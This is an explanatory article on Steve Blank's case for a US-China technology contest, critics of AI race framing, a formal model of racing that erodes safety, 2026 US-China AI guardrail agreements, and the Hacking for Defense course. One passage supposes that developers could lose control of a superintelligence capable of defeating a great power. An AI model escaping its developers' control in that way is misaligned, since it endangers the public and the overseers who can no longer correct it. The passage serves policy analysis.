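# Critics of Steve Blank's National-Security Framing of AI and Technology Competition

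## Blank's argument for a technology contest with China

Steve Blank, an American entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, argues that the United States is in a technology contest with China that it could lose, and that its startups, investors and universities should therefore work with its military. His argument is part of a wider debate about great power competition, the US policy term for long-term military, economic and technological rivalry with China and Russia. Critics object to treating AI as a race, to university courses in which students work on military problems, and to the Pentagon's reliance on weapons startups that depend on venture capital, whose investors expect a few large successes to pay for many failures. Few of these critics name Blank. Most write about defense-innovation advocates in general, who want the Pentagon to buy faster and more widely from startups and commercial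 technology firms.

Blank joined the Air Force in 1972 and repaired fighter planes in Thailand during the Vietnam War, according to the Computer History Museum's *Get Out of the Building*. In *About Steve*, he lists eight technology companies in his career between 1978 and 1999, including a supplier of military intelligence systems. He calls two of the eight "craters" and one a "home run." He then wrote *The Four Steps to the Epiphany*, the basis of the Lean Startup method, in which founders test their guesses on customers early and change course quickly. In 2016 he helped start Hacking for Defense (H4D), a Stanford course, since copied elsewhere, in which student teams work on problems from military and intelligence agencies. In 2020 he joined the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, but he resigned that December to protest the dismissal of about half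 its members. He joined the Navy's science and technology board in 2023. In 2026 he spoke of both seats as current, but the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025) had ended the service of the department's advisers, with room for individual exceptions, so his present status is unclear.

Blank's institutional base is the Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation at Stanford, which he founded in 2021 with Joe Felter, its director, and Raj Shah, a former head of the Pentagon's technology office in Silicon Valley. Its first sponsor was the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy and Marine Corps. *The Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation at Stanford*, Blank's announcement of the center, notes that the office had sponsored Hacking for Defense since 2016. The U.S. Navy's announcement dates the launch to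 November 30, 2021, and lists three lines of work: teaching, training people already in national security, and policy outreach. Neither announcement gives the size of the grant. Both trace the start of Silicon Valley to an electronics laboratory for which the same office gave money to Fred Terman, Stanford's engineering dean, in 1946. Blank often cites that history as his example of military money at a university producing a commercial industry. The Navy has also helped pay for the center from which he makes his case, which somewhat affects how students and faculty receive his argument, though not whether it is right.

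### Competing with the Chinese state

Blank argues that American companies compete with the Chinese state, that the technologies that decide the contest come from commercial firms, and that the Pentagon buys too slowly to use them. He concludes that the country needs an alliance between its military and its startups, investors and students. Blank, Shah and Felter first set out most of this argument in *Regaining America's Technological Edge*, a February 2021 essay for *The National Interest*.

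They began with military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian companies' and universities' technology available to its armed forces. They argued that Beijing had removed the barriers between companies, universities and the army, and that its National Intelligence Law obliged citizens and firms to help with defense and intelligence work. They said the Communist Party was also placing its own people in the leadership of private businesses, which by their estimate produced 60 percent of the country's output. They read the fall of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, as a warning to every other Chinese chief executive. They concluded that an American firm that thinks it is competing with a Chinese company is competing with the Chinese government.

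Blank still holds this view. In *Service in Silicon Valley*, a 2026 interview with Murawczyk for the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, he said that a Chinese company must offer whatever it is working on to the military, or at least let the military understand it, and must have a party representative inside the firm. This is his own description of what the policy requires of companies. The first step of the argument also depends on how much technology actually reaches the army and whether having a party official inside a firm makes it more or less competitive, which his description doesn't cover.

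In the 2021 essay, Blank and colleagues argued that the United States won the Cold War partly because state control, with its purges and jailings, stifled Soviet invention, while American investors backed troublemakers. If that is right, the humbling of Jack Ma should be good news for American competitors, which is a difficulty for the essay. Blank's other writing suggests an answer, though he does not present it as one. *Here's What Happened When Deputy Secretary of Defense Dr Kathleen Hicks Visited* (Blank, 2022) described China as pulling ahead by copying the American methods of combining commercial technology with academic research and handing the result to the army. On that account, China differs from the Soviet Union because it has real entrepreneurs for the party to direct. Blank leaves open whether the party can keep directing them without driving them off.

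Blank describes the contest differently on different occasions. In his resignation letter to the Pentagon, Blank (2020) warned that for the first time in a century the United States was "no longer guaranteed to win the next war." He was more guarded in his notes for a Stanford course the following year, which West Point's Modern War Institute published. He wrote that the issue was the shape of the world order, not which nation comes in first, and that coexistence with China would take cooperation as well as competition. The reading list included Emma Ashford's "Great Power Competition is a Recipe for Disaster," and students had to discuss whether "great power competition" was an accurate or useful term. His caution had limits, since in the same notes he described China as playing a decades-long game to replace the American-led order with a "neo-totalitarian model." Still, critics who say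 Blank simply believes that one side will win and the other lose have to account for his more guarded statements.

### Commercial technology and a slow buyer

Large defense contractors and government laboratories developed most military technology during the Cold War. Blank and colleagues argued that by 2021 consumer demand and the hope of profit were driving most of what an army needs, from AI and microelectronics to drones and access to space, and that many of the leading suppliers were Chinese. Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses.

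Blank's best examples come from the war in Ukraine. *As Silicon Valley Tries to Enlist, the Pentagon Strangles Innovation* (Blank, 2022) cites commercial satellite images, some from a company that began as a Hacking for Defense team; the Starlink terminals that restored internet service after a Russian cyberattack; and startups' drones, which carried supplies and flew reconnaissance. These cases show that commercial products can matter in a war within weeks. They are weaker evidence about the weapons a war with China would require, and Blank partly concedes this. He told Brad Christian of *The Cipher Brief* in November 2025 that no startup is building an aircraft carrier or a joint strike fighter, and he called it inane to suppose that startups could supply everything the military needs.

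Chips fit the argument less well. In the Murawczyk interview, Blank worries that the most advanced logic chips come from TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. He calls semiconductors the oil of the 21st century and thinks the United States could end up at war over them. As the argument requires, a commercial firm makes the decisive technology. But the danger comes from the location of its factories, which faster Pentagon buying would not change. In 2021 he and his co-authors proposed a different remedy for that problem, heavy public investment in critical industries, and he has since approved of the administration's effort to decouple the American economy from China's.

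Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had founded the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made the starkest claim about military AI in Blank's teaching. As a guest speaker, he told the 2020 class that an American force full of AI would not by itself guarantee victory over China in twenty years, but that an American force without AI would face an unacceptable risk of defeat by a Chinese force that had it. Blank paraphrased the talk in his notes and urged readers to study it in full. Shanahan's reasoning supports adopting AI as insurance, which is a more modest argument than the case for winning a race.

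Blank also argues that the Pentagon moves too slowly. In 2022 he wrote that a major program took between nine and 26 years to put a weapon in a soldier's hands, compared with 18 months or less at commercial speed. In November 2025, in *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed*, he gave a range of eight to 16 years from a written requirement to delivery, although the stages he lists can add up to about 21. These figures are best treated as rough estimates. He traces the delay to a planning and budgeting system that Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, introduced in 1962 to control costs. He thinks it worked well enough against the Soviet Union, whose own system was just as cumbersome.

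Blank stresses speed because he expects a short war with little warning. He said in Semafor's *Steve Blank laments the state of U.S. defenses* (2023) that a fight over Taiwan "might be over in 90 days," which would leave no time to convert industry as the United States did after Pearl Harbor. In *How to Fix a Broken Defense Department to Beat China and Russia* (November 2024), he put the time left to prepare for a possible major war at as little as 18 months, a lower bound that passed in May 2026.

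This part of Blank's argument has changed most, because the government has acted on it. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced that the department would look first for products already on the market, and that single executives would run whole portfolios of weapons with authority to trade cost against schedule and performance. Blank called the overhaul "big, bold and brave and long overdue." Two months later he was less sure. In *Making the wrong things go faster at the Department of War*, Blank (2026) warned that the new executives might judge projects by whether a prototype works and soldiers like it, without first asking whether it addresses the right problem. He wanted every program to begin with a wide search for problems, each summarized in ten lines covering what needs solving, why nobody can solve it now, what a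 solution would take, and how the military would pay for it and field it. His proposal applies the Lean Startup method to weapons, and in making it he concedes that the department could buy faster and still buy the wrong things.

### The civil-military alliance

In 2021, Blank and colleagues proposed a "Civil-Military Alliance" that would use incentives where China uses coercion. By their count, American venture capitalists were investing $150 billion a year, and the alliance was meant to direct some of that money toward military needs. Each armed service would pick one or two startups as winners and buy heavily from them. Large contractors would get incentives to acquire startups, and government laboratories would have to work with the new firms. In 2022, Blank also called for contracts above $100 million, large enough to interest well-funded companies, and for tax holidays to attract private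 investors.

Blank went furthest in his 2024 essay, which proposed that the incoming Trump administration outsource advanced weapons development in AI, drones, space, biotechnology, networking and cyber operations to private industry. His model was the Office of Scientific Research and Development, through which civilian scientists ran much American weapons research in the Second World War. A new office would choose suppliers by who could deploy best and fastest, rather than by lowest price, and would guarantee production contracts to the winners. The traditional services and contractors would keep the ships, aircraft and other systems that need decades of support. The five people he thought fit to run the office included his co-author Shah and Stephen Feinberg, then known as the head of the private equity firm Cerberus.

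Feinberg became Deputy Secretary of Defense instead, which explains why Blank told Murawczyk in the 2026 interview that the contest "is a battle between Private Equity and the Communist Party." Private equity firms typically buy established companies, cut the unprofitable parts and reorganize the rest. Blank said private equity had in effect acquired the Pentagon's purchasing system and was treating it the same way, throwing out 3,000 pages of rules. In his 2021 version of the contest, the American side consisted of founders and venture investors whom the Pentagon failed to understand. By 2026 financiers were running the Pentagon's purchasing, and Blank, who Semafor reports has both invested in and advised defense companies, welcomed the change.

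Students do not appear in the 2021 essay but enter Blank's argument with the Gordian Knot Center. His announcement of its founding listed "exceptional students willing to help the country win the Great Power Competition" among Stanford's strengths, along with access to risk capital. He justifies involving students differently from involving startups. Slow purchasing is a reason to change how the Pentagon buys, which the 2025 overhaul attempted without involving undergraduates. For students, Blank appeals to leadership and service. He argues that the country needs people who understand both technology and policy, and he told Murawczyk that young people are looking for a mission. A reader could therefore accept everything he says about weapons buying and still think that the classroom is the wrong place to act on it.

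Blank also values universities for their basic research, a position somewhat at odds with his enthusiasm for private capital. In the same interview, he said the administration's plan to cap universities' indirect research costs at 15 percent amounted to a decision to kill basic research, and he had no patience with officials who ask why startups cannot do the work instead. He compared the plan to Ming China burning its treasure fleet. On this view, the United States could lose its lead through its own budget choices, whatever China does.

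### AI's dangers in Blank's account

Blank acknowledges that AI may do harm. Asked by Murawczyk what students should know about technology and national power, he moved from Taiwan's chips to the surveillance of Americans. He said that every AI doorbell is now a surveillance node and that the tax authorities have already shared data with the Department of Homeland Security. He expects AI to make this "serious internal problem about civil liberties" worse. Five years earlier, his course notes said that facial recognition, biometrics and social credit had turned China into a "surveillance dystopia," and he now sees some of the same danger in the United States. He also described disinformation as uncontained since the last election.

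Blank's remarks on AI that writes its own successor are harder to classify. He said this was the thing he would be watching for, and that there would then be "no limit to scale." He expected it to be bigger than the microprocessor, the personal computer or the internet, and called it a singularity, though not in the way people imagine. He did not say what might go wrong. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank (2026) did warn of AI-driven cyberattacks, but the remedies he proposed were faster defenses. He also told British officials that it was too late to regulate AI, and he has not called for slower development despite the dangers he sees.

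### Which steps the critics attack

Some critics object to race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. Their objection applies to the first step of Blank's argument. If the rivalry is less total than Blank believes, or if talk of a race makes it worse, the other steps lose some of their urgency. These critics write about the wider group of people who use race framing.

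Some critics object to the students' role in the alliance because they oppose military work in the classroom. Student activists at Stanford criticize Blank and his program by name. Other critics have doubts about venture-backed weapons firms. They question the role of startups and investors in the alliance, and the assumption that companies good at commercial products will deliver weapons that work, in quantity and at a fair price. These critics mostly address defense-innovation advocates in general. Blank has replied directly to few critics.

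## Whether race rhetoric weakens AI safety and cooperation

Critics of race framing argue that the United States and China are not really in a race, that talk of a race can start one, and that developers who believe they are racing cut back on safety. The evidence for each claim is different. The critics direct these arguments at the officials, executives and analysts who describe a race between the two countries, and do not single out Blank. How much of the criticism applies to him depends on what kind of contest he has in mind.

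### Whether AI development is a race

Scharre (2021) concluded in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that there was no arms race in AI. Scharre, then director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who applied the term only where rivals' military budgets grow abnormally fast in response to each other. Budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and in an arms race by more than 10 percent. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

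The Pentagon's AI budget request has since grown, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 31 percent a year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. (These figures evidently cover less than Scharre's.) Growth of 31 percent across a whole military budget would signal an arms race, but AI was too small a part of the total for that. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition" over which organizations can make use of the technology. Blank could accept that description, since his complaint is that the Pentagon adopts commercial technology too slowly.

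The word "race" also implies a finish. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has none, because a lead rarely lasts. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the model's release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. An American company that speeds up may therefore speed up its Chinese competitors too. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on skills that nobody can copy from a paper. These exceptions matter for Blank because the contest he describes covers chips, drones and space as well as AI.

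The best argument that the AI race has a finish line is that a self-improving AI system could turn a small lead into a permanent one. Blank takes that possibility seriously. Arbel and Tokson answer the general argument by saying that returns usually diminish, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would hold back the leader while others caught up. Both positions are forecasts, and the claim that there is no finish line will be hard to defend if AI does begin to speed up its own development sharply.

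Other critics say China is not running the race Americans describe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction." He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. They thought Beijing cared more about spreading AI through the economy and saw no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A Transformer article that draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the government has not brought computing power under central control, which a state-led AGI program would require. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, does mention exploring paths to general AI, though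 in cautious terms.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to Blank's argument. A China that spreads AI through its factories and gives its army access to the results through military-civil fusion is roughly the competitor he describes, whether or not its leaders want AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar distinction in *The Manhattan Trap*. They criticize a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task) but say the United States can pursue a general technological lead without such a race. Blank mostly argues for a general lead.

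### How talk of a race could start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race. The description could do harm even if there were no race, because governments act on what they believe about each other. Scharre, like Arbel and Tokson, explains this through the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The United States invests in military AI to keep up, China sees a threat and invests too, and each side then has more evidence that the race is real.

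The effect of race rhetoric depends on what each government wants. Advocates of racing often assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In that case rhetoric hardly matters, since both would race without it. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. A government that announces a race for dominance then gives its rival a reason to join in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma and argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

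Katzke and Futerman argue that a government that thought through the racers' own assumptions would rather not race, provided it could check that its rival had stopped too. If the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China would have reason to attack American data centers before the project was complete. A system able to defeat a great power would also endanger the country that built it if its developers lost control. Even an obedient system would give the people who ran it enough power at home to end liberal democracy.

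Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to reach superintelligence first, doubts that such restraint would last. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he wrote that a country a few months behind might stay behind for good, so in a tight race any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. This is the weakest part of their proposal, because companies train their most advanced models in commercial data centers and sell access to the public. If Blank is right about military-civil fusion, inspectors would find it even harder to separate civilian from military work in China.

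There is little evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese behavior. Transformer reports one Chinese participant's complaint, at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, about the first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance. The participant said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Chinese policy has also influenced American rhetoric, since American alarm took off in 2017 after China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

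It is better documented that people use race rhetoric against American regulation. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI." After President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, his adviser David Sacks defended the decision by pointing to DeepSeek's progress. These cases don't show that the rules would have survived without the race argument, because many of the companies that opposed them also had commercial reasons to do so.

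### What racing does to safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to show why racing might be dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

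Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below s − D. Overtaking is then worth about s − D to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI will work. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI will work multiplied by the value the follower puts on that outcome. The follower does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than D/e, so the leader chooses safety of exactly D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

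| Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster when D = 0.2 | Chance of disaster when D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% |

Within each column, the teams' abilities stay the same and only their enmity, e, changes. Rhetoric can raise e in this model. If political leaders persuade their countries that the other side's victory would be catastrophic, the trailing team becomes willing to take more risk to prevent it, and the leading team has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

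The table also partly supports people who want a larger American lead, since a larger lead (D) makes the leader safer. But safety depends on D divided by enmity (e), so a policy that doubles the lead doesn't improve safety if it also doubles the enmity. Restrictions on selling chips to China could plausibly increase both.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have an enmity level (e) of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.6. The chance of disaster is 70 percent if neither team knows either team's capability, and 80 percent if both teams know both. In this example, frequent reports on who is ahead would do harm even if they were accurate.

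The model is a simplification that assumes the smallest advantage guarantees victory, only the winner can cause a disaster, and there is a single finish line. Anyone who agrees with Arbel and Tokson that AI has no finish line cannot simply apply these percentages. The model also takes enmity as given, whether or not it is justified. If a Chinese victory would spread what Blank has called a "neo-totalitarian model," then a high e is an accurate judgment, and softer language could lower it only by misleading people. Armstrong and colleagues exclude values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Someone who considers the enmity justified could accept their mathematics and still decide that the extra risk is worth taking.

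Some experimental evidence suggests that competition affects people in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a study in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers attributed unsafe choices partly to early momentum, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, and not only to participants' taste for risk. However, the risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. All the groups also faced the same competition, so the study does not test whether race rhetoric adds to the effect.

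Scharre gives a military example that bears on Blank's demand for speed. The V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline, so this is evidence about haste rather than about competition with foreign rivals. Scharre also notes that the F-35 fighter entered production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to go from concept to first deployment. A slow program can still skip important steps, and shortening it would not by itself fix that.

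Scharre wants the Pentagon to adopt AI, but he puts better testing first. He also advises governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race," which could encourage other countries to take shortcuts. By contrast, Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, as saying that military AI will be a race in which speed wins, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." (Alignment means how well an AI system's goals match what people intend.) Hegseth's statement is good evidence that race framing can lower the priority officials give to safety, though it does not show whether the department has dropped any tests.

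### Blank on regulation and cyberattacks

Blank told the UK Foreign Office that it was too late to regulate AI: "The toothpaste has already left the tube." That is plausible for models that anyone can download, since no government can recall them. It is less persuasive for models not yet trained, because the most advanced ones need large data centers that governments can find and inspect. Governments could also still agree on rules for how armies use AI, including software already released.

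Blank's April 2026 essay on Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws, comes closer to race framing. He wrote that whichever side puts AI into use faster holds a widening advantage "measured in powers of two every four months," and that a defensive effort that is adequate today would be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two. The figures are correct for a four-month doubling, but he gives no source for that rate and does not say exactly what doubles. They also hold only if defenders do not improve. If attackers' capabilities doubled every four months and defenders' every eight, the gap would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year.

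The essay does not name China or mention the critics of race framing. Blank worries that within a year at most, tools once available only to states will reach "script kiddies," unskilled attackers who rely on other people's software. He lists county water utilities, regional hospitals and small-town electric cooperatives among the likely victims. This prediction is hard to reconcile with a lead that keeps doubling, because it implies advanced capabilities spread to everyone within months, much as Arbel and Tokson argue. One possible answer is that the advantage comes from using the tools quickly, not from having them, and Blank does say the main constraint will be an organization's ability to change what it deploys.

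Blank's fear of unskilled attackers is also a reason for cooperation, though he does not draw that conclusion. Chinese hospitals and utilities presumably have old software too, and neither government gains when an amateur shuts one down. The two countries could warn each other of attacks and share fixes. But intelligence agencies rely on undisclosed flaws, and Blank expects them to search for new ones as companies fix the old ones. Each government would therefore have reason to help fix the flaws that criminals use while keeping quiet about the ones its own spies need.

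### Cooperation in 2026

Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026 that safety standards and international agreements are inconceivable if the only question is who finishes first. Events later that year suggest this claim is too strong. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping urged safeguards during his September visit to the White House, while Trump resisted curbs. They still agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

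Trump's reason for resisting supports the critics, however. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a November speech covered by the same report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while continuing to compete. Earlier in the year, he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. By November, he evidently thought competition left room for joint work on safety.

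Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, just after Washington had tightened restrictions on chip exports, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that they also agreed humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither side explained how this would work. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments have shown that they can compete and talk at the same time, as Blank's 2021 course notes said they would need to, but they have announced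 nothing that would clearly oblige either of them to give up speed for safety.

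## Whether Hacking for Defense militarizes universities

Students join Blank's proposed civil-military alliance through the course Hacking for Defense. Student activists at Stanford criticized the course by name in 2017. Most other critics of military work on campus, in the United States and Britain, write about research contracts, arms companies and defense ministries, and mention the course in passing or not at all.

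*Weaponising Universities* (Ajonye, 2024), a report for the British groups Campaign Against Arms Trade and Demilitarise Education, defines the militarization of academia as using academic labor and resources for military purposes, and also shaping academic institutions to fit military goals. Hacking for Defense meets the first part by design, because its students spend ten weeks on military and intelligence problems. Whether it meets the second is harder to establish, because that depends on how far it has changed the universities that teach it.

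### How the course works

Agencies supply the problems that students work on in the course. Fourteen agencies submitted 24 problems for the first class, according to Stanford News' *New Stanford class targets U.S. national security problems with Silicon Valley-style innovation*. Army Cyber Command, for example, wanted to know whether machine learning could help it understand and disrupt adversaries' use of social media. Blank (2016) explained in *Hacking for Defense @ Stanford* that organizers vet the problems and give students only unclassified versions.

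Students apply alone or in teams of four, and the instructors interview them before admitting them. According to Stanford University's *Class Details*, each team gets a mentor from business, a contact at the agency and an active-duty officer as liaison. It must interview at least ten people a week, mostly likely users of a solution and the officials who would have to approve or buy it. The team then builds a minimum viable product, a first version just good enough to test an idea, and presents its progress every week to instructors, who criticize it in front of the class. Afterwards the agency may pay for further development, and some teams look for private investors.

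Much of the work is finding out that the original problem was the wrong one. *Hacking for defense* (Treseder and Halford, 2016), an article for an Army magazine, described a team that set out to build wearable health sensors for Navy divers. After more than 100 interviews, the students concluded that the divers were spending too long underwater because they lost their bearings, so they built and tested a GPS buoy instead. The instructors expect such changes. In *Lean Launch Pad 2026 @ Stanford*, Blank (2026) called the freedom students feel in the parent course "a carefully designed illusion," since the teachers know from the start that most first guesses will be wrong.

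The most disputed project of 2016 came from a team that called itself Skynet, the name of the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The project used computer vision to help drones identify enemy combatants, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Hacking for Defense’ class puts Stanford’s relationship with military center stage* (2017). Treseder and Halford described it more mildly, as using drones to make small units more aware of their surroundings and to reduce soldiers' mental strain. To understand that strain, the students ran an obstacle course carrying 40-pound sandbags. Team member Olga Musayev later said the team was exploring funding from several federal agencies.

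Both descriptions of Skynet may be accurate, because software that picks out an armed man can both warn soldiers and give them a target. Neither account mentions a weapon on the drone or says that any unit used the software in combat.

### From 32 students to about 70 universities

Blank counted 32 students in the first class, chosen from more than 70 applicants, while Treseder and Halford give 34 students and nearly 60 applicants. Eight other universities had adopted the course by about 2017, according to Small Wars Journal, and more than 40 American ones had by 2021, according to King's College London's *Students solve problems in hackathon for the Ministry of Defence*. Blank's *Hacking for Defense @ Stanford 2026* put the total at 70 in June 2026, including more than 20 in Britain and the first in Poland and Germany.

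These totals are approximate. Sullivan (2025), in *In this popular Stanford class, students build tech for the military*, counted 55 American universities. If Blank's 70 includes more than 20 British ones, fewer than 50 can be American, so either some universities have dropped the course or the two counts use different rules. Sullivan also reports that the course has been a federal program since 2017, funded through the annual defense authorization act. The Pentagon has therefore paid to spread the course as well as supplying the problems students work on.

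The usual count of companies started through Hacking for Defense is 78, which a program spokesperson gave to Contreras for *Steve Blank Was Hacking for Defense Before It Was Cool*, a 2026 article in the business magazine Inc. Defense and Munitions had earlier reported 62 companies from more than 850 teams, or 7.3 percent. The Common Mission Project, the American charity behind the course, now claims 85. These figures are consistent with steady growth, and 78 companies from more than 1,000 projects is nearly the same rate as before. But the organizers supplied both the 78 and the 85, and they do not say what counts as a startup or how many of the companies still exist.

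A rate below 8 percent also means that most teams across all the universities do not start a company. But Blank told Contreras that every Stanford team in the past few years had gone on to develop a defense startup or to work with or for the government. Criticism of the Stanford class as a source of defense companies may not apply to the same course elsewhere.

### The Stanford critics of 2017

Dan Walls, then a doctoral student and a member of Students for Alternatives to Militarism, made three objections in the Stanford Daily's article. His broadest was that the course involved civilians in military development and so amounted to "embedding military functions within a civil institution." He said a university should not serve the needs of violent organizations.

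E.J. Miranda, a university spokesperson, replied that the military had no input into Stanford's policies or planning, that the university did no classified research, and that the course used only unclassified information. Stanford had banned classified research partly because of unrest in the late 1960s, when the April 3rd Movement, a student campaign against the Vietnam War, protested against the university's military ties. The unrest also helped bring about the removal of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) and a break with the Stanford Research Institute, which had links to the Pentagon. Military recruiters returned to campus in 2011 and ROTC in 2013, but Stanford kept the ban on classified research.

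Hacking for Defense complies with that ban. The instructors designed it as "fundamental research" whose results anyone may share, according to GovFresh's *Hacking for Defense lessons learned*, and Blank posts the teams' final presentations online. This openness partly answers Ajonye's complaint that military secrecy makes science less open, but it doesn't answer Walls, who objected to the purpose of the work. Protesters in the 1960s likewise wanted ROTC gone even though it was never secret.

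Walls also distrusted the method. He said startups talk of "failing fast," and he feared that such short-term thinking would suit American military intervention. With a project like Skynet, he added, "you're talking about people's lives." The Lean Startup method partly addresses this concern, since students are supposed to fail during the interviews, when a mistake wastes a week's work. The diving team's first idea failed at that stage, before any diver depended on it.

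The required interviews, though, are with military or government users and stakeholders, according to Hacking for Defense's *About the course*. These people can tell a team whether soldiers would want its product. Students don't have to interview civilians whom Skynet's software might mistake for combatants, and a team could follow every rule of the course without finding out how often such mistakes happen.

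Blank's own observations about students using AI have since given Walls's worry some support. In 2026 students could build prototypes in hours that used to take weeks, which Blank found let them "make bad ideas go faster." They mistook a polished product for an understanding of the problem. Next time he will require explicit hypotheses and experiments with every prototype. He was worried about products nobody needs rather than casualties, but some of that year's projects were weapons. One team worked on guidance for a cheap drone that could find and hit an attacker at night, and another on munitions for small drones. Others studied mineral processing and the surface of the moon.

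Walls's third objection has gained the most force. He argued that someone who starts a company to supply the military has a reason to support going to war, "because you're making money off of it." The course's supporters played down the money at the time. Pete Newell, the retired Army colonel who founded the course with Blank and Joe Felter, told the news site Nextgov that the aim was not to create companies or make money. Treseder and Halford wrote that funding was not the point. But Steven Weinstein, another Stanford instructor, told the Daily that a number of teams had received seed money from the Pentagon's innovation unit.

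By June 2026 Blank was describing the class as "a national security incubator" and said that most of its teams form defense companies. He attributed the change to abundant venture capital and to a Pentagon that now buys from startups. His teaching team included the head of Lockheed Martin's venture fund and a venture partner at Shield Capital, an investment firm. Stanford's course page still says that the class is "most definitely not an incubator." Blank told Contreras that he never set out to create a military incubator, and the goals he published in 2016 support this, but Newell's assurance is no longer accurate for the Stanford class.

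The financial interest Walls identified is better understood as an interest in high military spending than in war, because a weapons company can profit from preparations for a war that never comes. He offered no evidence about founders' opinions, so none of this shows that they come to favor war. But their financial interest could still influence what they say about threats such as China, which is a reason to ask who pays them when they testify or write.

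### The draft and the student survey

The founders and instructors did not answer Walls. When the Daily contacted them, they referred the newspaper to Miranda. The Daily also quoted remarks Blank had made to Wired, which are easy to mistake for a reply.

Blank told Wired that ending the draft was "a giant science experiment" and that the results were in. Without conscription, he said, presidents and Congress could fight abroad without involving the public, and the country was now in perpetual wars. On this view, a course that brings students into contact with the military gives more citizens a stake in how the country uses it. Many opponents of American intervention share Blank's diagnosis.

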